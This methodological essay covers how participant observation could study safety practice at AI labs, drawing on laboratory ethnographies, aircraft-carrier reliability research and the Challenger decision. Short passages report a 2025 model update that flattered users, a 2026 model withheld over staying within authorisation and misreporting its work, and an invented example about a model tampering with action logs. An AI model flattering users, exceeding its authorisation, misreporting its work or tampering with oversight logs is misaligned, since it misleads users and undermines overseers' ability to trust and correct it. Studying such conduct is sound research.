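# Ethnography and participant observation in the study of safety practice at AI labs

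## What participant observation is and what counts as safety practice

Ethnography is research that describes a group's working life from long first-hand contact, usually combining observation, interviews and documents. Its central technique is participant observation, in which the researcher gathers evidence by being present during the work and taking some part in it. Anthropologists made this their standard method in the early twentieth century. Sociologists later used it to study hospitals, police forces and factories, and Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar used it to study a science laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a newer and more guarded setting for this research. Outsiders can read what these companies publish about risk, but they know much less about what staff do when a test on an unreleased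 model gives a worrying result.

### One release decision, recorded four ways

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users.

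Beyond that, the public accounts give less detail and don't quite agree. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay over concerns that the company's own researchers had voiced. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a scrapped release and poor scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Both accounts can be true, but they leave open whether the scores or the researchers' worries came first, who (if anyone) argued for shipping anyway, and whether the standard for release was the same before the results arrived. OpenAI's developer conference was a day away, and Jackson points out that dropping a model just before it would hurt.

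A researcher who wanted to know how that decision came about could start with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs precautions according to the risks a model presents (Fortune, 2026). A company's published rules on which model capabilities or risks require which safeguards are generally called a safety framework. She would learn from it which safeguards should apply, and she could sometimes check whether they did. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in the earlier Astra model, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. But she could not learn from the framework how a team argues over a result close to a threshold.

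A researcher can survey hundreds of staff and might find that, say, 80 percent feel free to raise a safety concern. She can compare that figure across teams and years, but she won't learn whether anyone raised a concern about a particular model unless she already knew to ask. In an interview, a member of the release team can explain why an objection persuaded him, which no survey item would capture. However, he can describe the decision only from his own position, and he already knows how it turned out.

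An observer writes down events in the order they happen. A test score goes up on the screen, somebody suggests rerunning the test with a different prompt, a manager asks what a delay would cost, and the person who built the test stops talking. If the observer has been there for a month, she also has notes on what these people thought of the test before it produced an unwelcome score. Howard Becker and Blanche Geer, two sociologists, argued in 1957 that the most complete form of sociological data combines an event, what came before and after it, and the participants' explanations at each point. They treated it as a yardstick for other data. Researchers who rely on interviews have disputed this ranking. The observer's detailed record covers only one team and the meetings she was allowed to attend.

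OpenAI has published one account that suggests what such notes might contain. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review before the launch. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers, whose hands-on sessions the staff call "vibe checks", said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the trial and launched the update, began rolling it back on April 28, and later said that launching it was the wrong call. The account is candid, but it is a company's explanation of a decision that it already knew to be a mistake, and it leaves out how many testers raised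 concerns, to whom, and what answer they got.

### Safety practice and where to watch it

Safety practice is what staff do to find, discuss, decide on and reduce risks from AI systems, as distinct from written policy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes "responsible AI", an umbrella term for work on fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns, as everyday decisions and trade-offs as well as principles. Its review of 161 studies also gives a reason to distinguish practice from policy. Research on regulated fields such as finance, human resources and healthcare found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

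An observer at an AI company could watch safety practice in several places:

- **Evaluation design.** An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Somebody picks the tasks and decides which score counts as a failure. Before the GPT-4o update OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems, so no score could have raised the alarm.
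- **Release meetings.** Here staff weigh results against a launch date. The observer can note which evidence gets discussed at length and which gets a nod.
- **Incident reviews.** After something goes wrong, a group settles on a cause. Earlier drafts of the review, and the explanations that dropped out of them, are often more informative than the final text.
- **Handling of dissent.** A tester says that the model feels off. Does anyone log it or ask a follow-up question, and does she speak up the next time?
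- **Exceptions to rules.** A team waives a test or extends a deadline once. Over months an observer can see whether the waiver becomes routine.

Much of the safety practice at an AI lab happens in chat threads and shared documents, so an observer without an account on the company's systems will miss a lot of it, even if she is in the office every day.

Few researchers have observed safety practice directly. Of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three used contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches people do their own work and asks them questions as they go. Most of the evidence about AI practitioners in this literature is therefore self-reported.

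### How fieldwork becomes a finding

*Problems of Inference and Proof in Participant Observation* (Becker, 1958) is the classic account of how participant observers get from what they see to what they conclude. It draws on a study of a medical school in the 1950s, in which Becker and his colleagues went to lectures with students, followed them on ward rounds, ate with them and took night call with them, and wrote about five thousand single-spaced pages of description. Becker complained that researchers with this kind of material seldom show how they reached their conclusions, so readers have to take them on faith.

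A researcher needs permission before she can observe work inside an AI company. A gatekeeper is a person or office that can grant, limit or end her access, and a company may have several, such as a team lead, the lawyers and the security staff. The terms they negotiate limit what she can find. These terms cover which meetings she may attend, which documents she may open, and whether the company gets a redaction right, meaning a contractual power to remove information from her report before publication.

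She then has to choose which sites and events to observe. The police study in GAEN's *Putting Anthropology and Ethnography into Policy Practice* (2026), a collection from a network of British government anthropologists, gives one example. England and Wales had made coercive control (a pattern of domination in domestic abuse) a crime in 2015, and researchers from the College of Policing wanted to know how officers used the law. They accompanied officers in two forces for 44 complete shifts, more than 350 hours. A researcher who attended only promising calls would miss the ones where an officer could have used the offence but didn't. The team found that even some officers who understood the law well were reluctant to use it. At an AI company, a researcher could similarly follow one model from its first evaluation to its release, or sit through every launch review for three months, including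 the routine ones.

Field notes are the dated written record of what was said and done. A note might read: "2:10 pm. R. calls the score noise. No one replies. M. moves to the next item." The observer records her interpretation separately, such as a guess that the team has stopped trusting the test, so that she can later drop the guess and keep the note. Becker also gave more weight to a remark someone volunteered than to a yes to the observer's question, because the question may have planted the idea. He asked whether the speaker had seen the event or only heard about it, whether vanity or expediency gave the speaker a reason to shade the story, and who else was present. His medical students voiced idealism about medicine when alone with an observer and cynicism among their friends. He treated the idealism as evidence of what they felt and the cynicism as evidence of what the group allowed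 them to show.

The researcher next codes the material, labelling passages by theme so that she can find every instance of, say, a tester's doubt and see what followed. Local slang is often a useful starting point. Becker's team heard a student call a patient a "crock", asked about it, and learned that the word meant someone with many complaints and no disease that a doctor could find. Students disliked such patients because they had come to learn to treat common illnesses and could learn nothing from a crock. Asking about the word thus led the team to the students' view of what medical school was for. An observer at OpenAI might start in the same way from "the bar" or "vibe check". Van Maanen and Kolb (1982), in *The Professional Apprentice*, say broadly that ethnography appeals to organisational researchers who think the social world is knowable only through the meanings people make and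 pass on in dealing with one another.

By now the observer has a provisional claim, perhaps that this team delays a release only when a number crosses a threshold. She should look for cases that contradict it, such as a model held back on a tester's hunch. Becker calls these negative cases, and each one forces her to revise or abandon the claim. He adds that some of the best evidence may be what she wrote down before she had a theory, because she couldn't have been trying to support it. A note from April 2025 that a tester found GPT-4o slightly off would have been evidence of this kind.

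Many ethnographers then show their draft to the people it describes. Participants catch factual errors, and when they reject an interpretation, their reasons become further data. Unlike a redaction right, this review is only advisory, so the researcher decides what to change.

The last step is writing up the study with identities hidden, which is hard in a small field. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study of responsible AI practitioners, identifies participants by letter codes and describes employers, job titles and technologies only in general terms. Even that may fail at a frontier company, where a description like "a senior safety manager at a firm that withheld a model in September 2026" nearly identifies the person. The more detail the author removes, the less a reader can check. Becker's partial remedy was to publish the "natural history" of a conclusion, which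 shows what form the evidence took at each stage, with the significant exceptions, so that readers can judge the inference without seeing all five thousand pages.

### From outsider to full member

Observers differ in how much of the work they share and in whether the people they study know why they are there. In 1958 the sociologist Raymond Gold described four roles that textbooks still use. The complete observer takes no part in the work. Someone who only watched recordings of release meetings would be one example. *Field Research*, a textbook chapter, places Barrie Thorne's observations of children in classrooms, cafeterias and playgrounds near this end. The observer-as-participant has brief, mostly formal contact, such as a single visit with interviews. The participant-as-observer works alongside people who know about the research, as Becker's team did. In Bechtel's summary of Gold, the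 complete participant takes a "natural" role in the group and tells no one the purpose.

Researchers learn more as they become more involved in a group, but each step has drawbacks. An incognito researcher hears what any member hears, as Becker observed, while a known researcher has to work out what the group thinks it should keep from her. But the incognito researcher deceives her colleagues and cannot openly interview them. At a company with confidentiality agreements and guarded model weights, she would probably also be breaking a contract.

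Full membership doesn't require secrecy, however. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) studies a company where its first author was the AI governance officer and ran a workshop with eight colleagues. They knew the officer was also a researcher, gave consent, and were assured that declining to take part in the research would not affect their jobs. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and took her own notes as a check on the insider's. Still, with so few participants, the insider could not promise complete anonymity. Employees may also find it awkward to refuse a colleague with a governance title, despite such an assurance.

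### Objections and safeguards

People may behave differently when they know someone is watching, an effect called reactivity. *The Practice of Social Research*, a textbook, treats this as a dilemma without a general solution, since there are ethical reasons not to lie about who you are, but telling the truth may change what you came to see. The usual safeguard is to observe for months, because few people can keep up a performance that long while also working to a deadline. This is less reassuring at an AI company than in a medical school, because staff who expect regulators or journalists to read the result have a lasting reason to be careful.

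Observers also rely on triangulation, or checking a finding against a different kind of evidence, such as notes against logs. This works well at AI companies because so much of the work is timestamped. If a manager says that the team saw a bad score only after the launch meeting, an observer can use the evaluation log to find out whether that is true, but not why nobody opened the file sooner. Agreement between two records is also weak evidence when the same team produced both on the same assumptions.

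A related worry is that the observer sees what she expects to see. Searching for negative cases guards against this, as does having a second observer take separate notes. Beuving, in *Problems of Evidence in Ethnography*, raises a harder problem: an ethnographer's observations are unique, and scientists value replication. No one can repeat the GPT-6.1 Astra meetings. A researcher can preserve her notes and let a reviewer inspect them in confidence, which tests her inferences but not whether she heard correctly. Beuving also raises the problem of social closeness to the people studied. At its worst, this closeness becomes capture, where the observer comes to serve their interests or share their assumptions. The standard precaution is regular discussion with colleagues who have no ties to the site.

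The last objection is that findings from one site may not hold elsewhere, and the main safeguard is to limit what the researcher claims. By studying a single team, she can establish that something happens, but not how common it is across the industry. She can also describe the conditions that produce it, so that others can look for those conditions elsewhere. Becker's students, for example, agreed among themselves to limit their work because they had too much of it, could talk to one another, and faced exams set by the faculty. A similar claim about AI releases might be that good metrics outweigh testers' doubts where testers cannot block a launch. Researchers could check that claim at a company that gives its testers a veto.

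Findings can also go out of date at the site where they were made. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. An ethnographer who had spent that spring at the company might have correctly written that metrics counted for more than hunches there, and been wrong by the autumn. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision suggests that a model's behaviour can now stop a release. The public record doesn't show whether a tester's unease could do so without bad scores.

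## Latour and Woolgar at the Salk Institute

In October 1975 Bruno Latour, a French philosopher, moved into an office in Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute for Biological Studies in La Jolla, California. Guillemin's group studied the substances through which the brain controls hormone-producing glands. Latour stayed until August 1977 and wrote up the material with Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist who had taken no part in the fieldwork. They believed their book, *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar 1979), was the first detailed study of scientists' daily work in its natural setting, and they added a long reply to critics in the revised edition of 1986. The book is most useful to researchers studying safety practice for its way of tracking how a tentative claim loses its qualifications as it passes from one document to the next.

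### How Latour got in

Latour had worked in the Ivory Coast, where white teachers at technical schools complained that their pupils could not "see in three dimensions". He found that the schools taught engineering drawing before the boys, most of them from country districts, had ever handled an engine. This made him suspicious of any sharp line between scientific and prescientific minds, and he wanted to try the same field methods on first-rate scientists. Guillemin, who also came from Burgundy, invited him to study the laboratory if he could fund himself. Fellowships from the Fulbright programme and NATO covered most of the cost, and the Salk Institute also gave him a grant.

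Latour got a desk close to the benches, free access to most discussions and to all the laboratory's archives and papers, and a part-time job as a technician. Gold would have called him a participant-as-observer, and he told the staff that he was taking notes on everything. He also collected drafts, letters, memoranda and data sheets, interviewed every member of the laboratory, and showed the scientists his own early drafts. But he could not tape-record discussions, and by his own account his English was very poor when he arrived, so there is reason for some caution about the fast technical dialogue in the book.

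Latour and Woolgar also decided to use only anecdotes they judged unlikely to have social or political repercussions. This excluded little that mattered to a book about how scientists establish facts. An observer at an AI company who applied the same rule might leave out what outsiders most need to know, such as an argument over a launch date.

### Five kinds of statement

Latour could not follow the laboratory's papers, but he could see how much of its work went into producing them. Technicians fed animals and chemicals into equipment that produced curves and figures, and researchers in the offices turned these into articles. He divided the annual budget by the number of articles and found that each cost about $60,000 in 1975 and $30,000 in 1976. When he asked what the articles meant, the scientists told him he was too interested in paper and should look at the findings.

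He sorted the sentences by their grammar instead. What he looked for was the modality, a phrase that qualifies or comments on a statement, such as "it is unlikely that" or "Smith reported that". Latour and Woolgar distinguish five types:

- **Type 1** is a conjecture. It usually appears at the end of a paper or in private talk.
- **Type 2** is a claim whose wording draws attention to the evidence for it, or to the lack of evidence.
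- **Type 3** is an assertion with a lighter qualification, often a source: "The structure of GH.RH was reported to be X."
- **Type 4** is the bare assertion found in textbooks: "The structure of GH.RH is X."
- **Type 5** is something so widely accepted that nobody mentions it, except to a newcomer.

Latour heard a type 5 statement made explicit when a scientist remarked on how rats behaved "in the grid test" and a colleague from another field asked what the test was. The scientist stopped, somewhat taken aback, and explained it like a teacher reading from a textbook.

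Statements can also move back down the scale. In one exchange, two researchers each questioned something the other treated as settled. One was describing a test involving the hormone LH when the other pointed out that melatonin inhibits LH, so the test might only be measuring melatonin. The first replied that he didn't believe the melatonin data, at least "not in my system".

Latour and Woolgar admit that grammar alone does not determine how factual a statement is. Adding a citation can weaken a claim by reminding readers that a particular person made it, or it can strengthen a claim that would otherwise seem unsupported. The analyst has to know the context, so a program that simply counted hedges in a company's safety reports would make many mistakes.

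### TRF(H) loses its history

Their main example is a substance from the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. It makes the pituitary gland release thyrotropin, which stimulates the thyroid. Guillemin's group called it thyrotropin releasing factor, or TRF. A rival group under Andrew Schally called it a hormone, TRH, and the book often uses TRF(H) to cover both. By 1962 specialists agreed that the brain controlled the release of thyrotropin, but nobody knew the structure of the substance responsible. They had only observed that animals given certain brain extracts responded differently from animals given a control.

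Most researchers assumed that TRF(H) was a peptide, a short chain of amino acids. In 1966 Guillemin's group reported that enzymes that normally break up peptides had not destroyed its activity, and suggested that it "might not be" a simple peptide. Schally's group had meanwhile found three amino acids in equal proportions, which later turned out to be the right ones. But they made up only 30 percent of the sample's weight, and Schally adopted Guillemin's suggestion in a firmer form, writing that the material appeared not to be a simple polypeptide. He tested synthetic combinations of the three amino acids, found none active, and concluded that the other 70 percent must be essential. He had set aside a correct result partly because of another laboratory's tentative suggestion. When Latour interviewed him about it in 1976, Schally said "We believed Guillemin" and, soon afterwards, "We never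 believed in it", but his papers from the 1960s fit the first answer much better.

In January 1969 the field's increasingly impatient American funders called the researchers to a meeting in Tucson. Roger Burgus, a chemist working with Guillemin, reported that the same three amino acids accounted for 80 percent of a purer sample. His group made all six possible sequences and, like Schally, found none active. This time they altered the molecules chemically, and one of the six became active. A further change produced a compound, pyroGlu-His-Pro-NH2, that behaved very much like the natural substance. The group still saw slight differences, and in July they stated flatly in print that TRF did not have this structure.

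In September, researchers on Schally's side submitted a paper declaring natural TRF and the synthetic compound identical, on evidence that Burgus did not accept as proof. That same month, Burgus managed to get the natural sample into a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules from the masses of their fragments. Nobody in the field could find a significant difference between its spectrum and the synthetic one. Researchers stopped writing that TRF was "similar to" the compound and wrote that it *was* the compound.

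Before then, fewer than 25 people had published 64 papers on isolating TRF(H). Afterwards, laboratories that had taken no part in the search could order it as a white powder from a chemical company. They cited only a few of the final papers, and those less and less over time. Textbooks of more than a thousand pages gave the discovery a few lines. The text no longer mentioned the failed enzyme test, the tons of animal brain tissue or Schally's wrong turn.

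Latour did not observe any of this because he arrived six years later. The TRF(H) chapter is based on published articles, fifteen interviews and the two groups' archives. Where the groups disagreed about the order of events, it mostly follows the account of the California group, which was hosting him. The chapter is strong document analysis, but it cannot show what the researchers said to each other as they dropped the qualifications from their claims.

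### Knorr Cetina, Traweek and Lynch

Other researchers entered laboratories at about the same time. Michael Lynch, one of them, recalls in Ziewitz and Lynch (2018) that such studies came to seem sensible after sociologists in Edinburgh argued that natural science could be investigated like anything else. The new ethnographers did not all have the same aims.

Karin Knorr Cetina spent a year from October 1976 at a government-financed research centre in Berkeley, where one scientist had agreed to be her main informant. She wanted to show that scientists make knowledge under local conditions, and that what they try next depends on those conditions as well as on theory. An ethnographer taking this approach at an AI company would ask whether a team chose a test because it was the best one or because it already ran on their system. Havstad (2020), in *Forty Years after Laboratory Life*, points out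 that Knorr Cetina generalised about "science" from a handful of scientists at one site. Knorr Cetina had joked about this herself and expected ill-disposed readers to remember it.

Sharon Traweek was more interested in the scientists than in any particular finding. For *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* (1988), she observed particle physicists at SLAC in California and KEK in Japan, and described their laboratories, careers and community values. Working in two countries helped her distinguish the habits of physicists from those of a single laboratory. The same design would suit a study of how safety researchers earn a reputation for good judgment, and whether raising alarms helps or hurts that reputation.

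Lynch did fieldwork in a neuroscience laboratory in 1975 and 1976, studying how researchers distinguished real features of brain tissue from artifacts introduced by the preparation or the instrument. As an ethnomethodologist, he studied the methods people use to make their activities orderly and intelligible to one another. Button explains in *A tale of two laboratories* that Lynch treated the scientists' own accounts of method and discovery as part of what organised their work, whereas Latour and Woolgar replaced those accounts with a sociological one. AI evaluators face a version of the neuroscientists' problem whenever they argue over whether a low score reflects the model or a bug in the test.

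### Does it help to know nothing?

Latour and Woolgar saw an observer's unfamiliarity with science as an advantage. They thought science has so much prestige that an observer who learns to see it as scientists do will end up repeating the account scientists give on guided tours. A newcomer asks why things are done at all. At an AI company, a newcomer might ask why a model passes a test at 50 percent, and learn that someone who has since left chose the number two years ago.

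The observer's ignorance in *Laboratory Life* is partly a literary device, though. Latour and Woolgar say that "the observer" in the second chapter is a fictional character, and they concede that nobody can be a total newcomer. Latour himself spent nearly two years in the laboratory and worked there as a technician.

Lynch (1982), in *Technical work and critical enquiry*, objected to the device. In Latour and Woolgar's summary of his criticism, their observer could not perform the laboratory's procedures competently or understand its technical reports, and playing the stranger cut the scientists' practices off from the objects they were about. The TRF(H) story gives this objection some force. Whether Burgus was prudent or merely slow in the summer of 1969 depends on how much a small difference between two chemical traces matters, and a reader of the book has to take a chemist's word for it.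 A worse case came later, when Latour wrote an essay treating Einstein's theory of relativity as thoroughly social. The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont argued that he had misunderstood basic concepts in the physics. Lawson (2020) recounts their attack in *Has Latour Real-ly Unravelled the Real*.

One remedy is to work in pairs. A sociologist and a former member of a radio astronomy group together wrote a 1976 history of British radio astronomy. The former astronomer quickly built rapport with interviewees over technical matters, but his presence made them see the sociologist even more as an outsider.

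Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, proposed that one person can learn enough of a specialism to speak its language fluently without being able to do its work. He calls this interactional expertise. In a 2006 test of his fluency, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered a specialist's questions in writing. Nine researchers in the field then read the unlabelled answers. Seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's, and two picked Collins's.

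Latour and Woolgar would reply that fluency is how observers go native, because they pick up the group's assumptions along with its vocabulary. Fluency also takes years to acquire, and someone who can talk convincingly about an experiment still may not be able to tell that it was badly run. But by 1986 Latour and Woolgar had softened their position. They wrote that what mattered was uncertainty about where the technical ends and the social begins, rather than exotic distance, and that an observer could maintain this uncertainty while working closely with the scientists.

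For safety research, the case for competence seems stronger the more the observer wants to judge a decision as well as describe it. A newcomer's questions are still useful, but she will soon stop asking them, so she should write them down in the first weeks and answer them once she knows more.

### The method without the philosophy

From TRF(H), Latour and Woolgar drew the much larger conclusion that scientists construct facts rather than discover them. They did not deny that facts or reality exist, but they argued, in a passage that Lawson quotes, that "out-there-ness" is "the consequence of scientific work rather than its cause". On this view, one cannot explain why chemists accepted the structure of TRF(H) by saying that the molecule really has it, because people start to speak of the real structure only once they have stopped arguing.

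Button objects that this discards the ordinary meaning of "discover". Somebody who discovers that a partner has been unfaithful learns something that was already true. The TRF(H) story also poses a difficulty, because Burgus's group treated six sequences in the same way and only one became active. Negotiation among chemists can explain which differences they took seriously, but it is hard to see how it could explain that result without appealing to the molecule's own properties.

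Scholars have mostly treated the two parts of the book separately. Havstad reports that they broadly accepted the statement types but argued over fact construction. She also repeated the fieldwork more than three decades after Latour, observing a gene expression laboratory at the Salk Institute almost weekly for about two years and conducting 21 interviews. Her results agreed remarkably well with the original ones. Her site was another biology laboratory at the same institute, so this extends the findings only slightly, and certainly not to a software company.

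A safety researcher can, and probably should, use the scale without accepting the larger thesis. A model that can help someone build a weapon has that ability whether or not its developers have agreed that it does.

To illustrate how the scale might work, here is an invented claim about whether a model tampers with the logs that record its actions.

| Document | Wording | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's message | "Maybe it leaves the logs alone? Nothing in 40 runs, but six crashed." | 1 |
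| Team's results page | "Early evidence suggests that the model does not tamper with logs. Long tasks untested." | 2 |
| Slide for the release meeting | "The evaluation team found that the model does not tamper with logs." | 3 |
| Published report | "The model does not tamper with logs." | 4 |
| Test plan for the next model | No mention of log tampering, because everyone knows that these models don't do it. | 5 |

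The table doesn't prove that anyone did anything wrong. The team may have run two thousand long tasks between writing the results page and the slide, which would have justified the plainer sentence, much as the mass spectrometer results justified Burgus's. Or the slide may have been short of space. An observer with access to dated drafts and evaluation logs could find out which, and if she had been at the meeting, she would also know whether the engineer spoke up.

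The scale would not capture some changes. If an editor replaced "tamper with logs" with "undermine human oversight", the sentence would stay at type 4, even though the new claim would go far beyond what anyone had tested. The scale also gives no special weight to the six crashed runs. A stranger would copy them into her notes with everything else, while someone who understood the test would ask whether the model had caused the crashes.

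## Safety work observed on aircraft carriers and reconstructed at NASA

Researchers who study hazardous work most want to understand events that are rare and that they cannot plan to witness. In the 1980s, a group from Berkeley instead watched US aircraft carriers on days when nothing went badly wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a disaster after it had happened. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she used NASA's own papers to find out why the agency launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) retraces how she did this, including her mistakes.

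### Three academics at sea

In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. La Porte had been a Marine Corps pilot and, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, got the team places on two carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how they followed the USS *Carl Vinson* and the USS *Enterprise*, under four captains, from training in California across the Pacific to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a new carrier. The paper mentions "considerable time" aboard but doesn't give the number of days, so it is hard to judge how much ordinary work they saw. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires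 were of little value because they assume the researcher already knows the basics of what is going on.

The researchers' best example of redundancy is the arresting gear, the system of cables that a landing jet hooks to stop. Crews below deck have to set the engines that control the cables for each aircraft's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can tear the hook off the plane, and too light a setting can let the plane roll off the deck into the sea. As operators repeat the settings, as many as a dozen people around the ship listen in. At first the researchers heard only chatter, but they later realised that experienced sailors were listening mainly for anything that didn't fit. By April 1987, when the *Enterprise* took its 250,000th such landing, its crews had made about a million settings, with no recorded case of a wrong one costing an aircraft.

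Experienced personnel guessed that the whole fleet had seen six or seven serious errors in twenty years. The Navy did not require reports of errors that were caught in time and kept no record of them. A researcher working from the files would have found a nearly perfect history and could not have known how often the listeners had caught an error in time.

The carriers ran well even though nearly the whole crew changed every forty months or so and half the officers left each year. Rochlin and colleagues describe the written guidelines as a "book of historical errors", useful for preventing known mistakes but not for making the whole ship work. Sailors learned how to run the ship on the job, from chief petty officers who had spent years on similar ships and from "sea stories" about what had happened elsewhere. One researcher tried arranging aircraft on the deck handlers' model and jammed it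 so badly that a real crew would have had to push a plane overboard. The group also saw the Navy cut two weeks of one carrier's preparation to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The crew got through after the referees adapted the evaluation, but the risks were visibly higher.

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop everything if he sees a danger. He does not need permission, and nobody penalises him if he is wrong. Officers from different units planned the next day's flights by arguing with each other, and a superior stepped in only when they could not agree. Roberts lists this pattern among the field's main findings as "deference to expertise". In emergencies and when the pace is high, the people with the relevant knowledge make the decisions, and in routine periods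 higher-ranking people make them again.

### How O-ring damage became acceptable

The shuttle's two booster rockets were stacks of steel cases. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between cases, so that the secondary ring would stop any hot gas that got past the primary. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch either ring. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how that expectation changed.

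Thiokol had calculated that the joint would close under pressure, but in a 1977 test it opened slightly, which meant the secondary ring might not seal. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wanted a redesign. Thiokol thought the effect was minor, and in 1980 NASA listed the joint as having a backup. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody reported this at the top-level review for the next flight. In December 1982 NASA accepted that it could not count on the secondary ring and reclassified the joint as one whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The joint now violated a rule requiring backups, so headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still thought the seal was redundant in all but the worst cases.

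When two more rings came back eroded in February 1984, the discussion turned to how much damage a ring could take. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring had sealed in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about five percent. NASA recorded in its problem log that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches".

Meanwhile, a safety check was making the damage more frequent. Technicians pumped air into each joint to check for leaks. Higher pressure made the test more reliable but blew holes in the protective putty, and the holes focused hot gas on the rings. In the first nine flights, only one joint between cases had shown damage. After the test pressure went up to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the missions had such damage. Engineers at both organisations knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because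 they wanted to be sure the rings could seal.

In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest so far. Soot got past primary rings, and heat reached a secondary one. Thiokol told NASA that the next flight could behave the same way and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". On a flight that April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The secondary ring eroded too, but held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a launch constraint that required reviewers to address the problem before each flight. He then waived it six times in a row. He attributed the failure to a weak leak test that had missed a bad ring, and he put no such constraint on the joints between cases. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the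 erosion analysis had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other.

On January 23, 1986, somebody marked the joint problem as closed in NASA's tracking system. Thiokol had requested the closure, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who first wrote the request, told the Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it". Mulloy said the entry was an error.

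Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts a departure from its own safety standard as normal. She found that, launch after launch, engineers treated new damage as a sign of danger, analysed it and redefined it as an acceptable risk. A safe landing then turned their decision into a precedent. The engineers didn't feel they were doing anything wrong, and they had a calculation for each step. But by 1985 they were comparing new damage with old damage rather than with the original expectation that gas would never reach the rings.

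She also asked why nobody stopped it. Managers and engineers had similar professional training and saw compromises between safety, cost and schedule as normal. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes because NASA lost an expensive booster if one failed, whereas eroded O-rings didn't cost it much.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters predicted about 26 degrees for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were worried, and at 8:45 that evening they joined a teleconference with NASA staff in Alabama and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The Commission took testimony from many of the participants.

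Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the sooty rings, argued that cold rubber would seal too slowly. NASA asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75 degrees. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, still recommended against launching below 53 degrees, the lowest temperature in their experience. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He may also have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, though he could not later recall when he said it and doubted that the other sites had heard.

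Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the Utah room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs. Both gave up when they saw they weren't getting through. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his position. At about eleven, Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

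Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that the motor was ready to fly. That evening it had tried to prove that the motor would fail, but couldn't. He didn't notice the reversal until days later.

The available data supported the engineers better than anyone in the discussion realised. The managers had compared only the flights with damaged rings, and those had taken place on both warm and cold days. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but only three incidents in twenty flights at 66 degrees or above. Mulloy did not pass the dispute on to the officials who made the final decision, because he considered it settled at his level. The Commission was surprised to find that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

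### What the archive could show

Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. The Commission had described schedule pressure, broken rules and managers who overrode their engineers, and she planned to use the case in a book about organisations that break the law. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's rules and found that none had broken them.

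Vaughan had been reading NASA's words as an outsider. When members of the Commission heard that Mulloy had "waived" a constraint, they thought he had ignored it. At NASA a waiver was a signed document that recorded an extra review. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, was astonished to see "acceptable risk" on the booster charts and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle. She then found a document from before the first flight explaining that engineers had to decide whether each remaining risk was acceptable. Like Becker's team with the word "crock", she learned how the group thought by working out what its words meant, though she worked mostly from documents.

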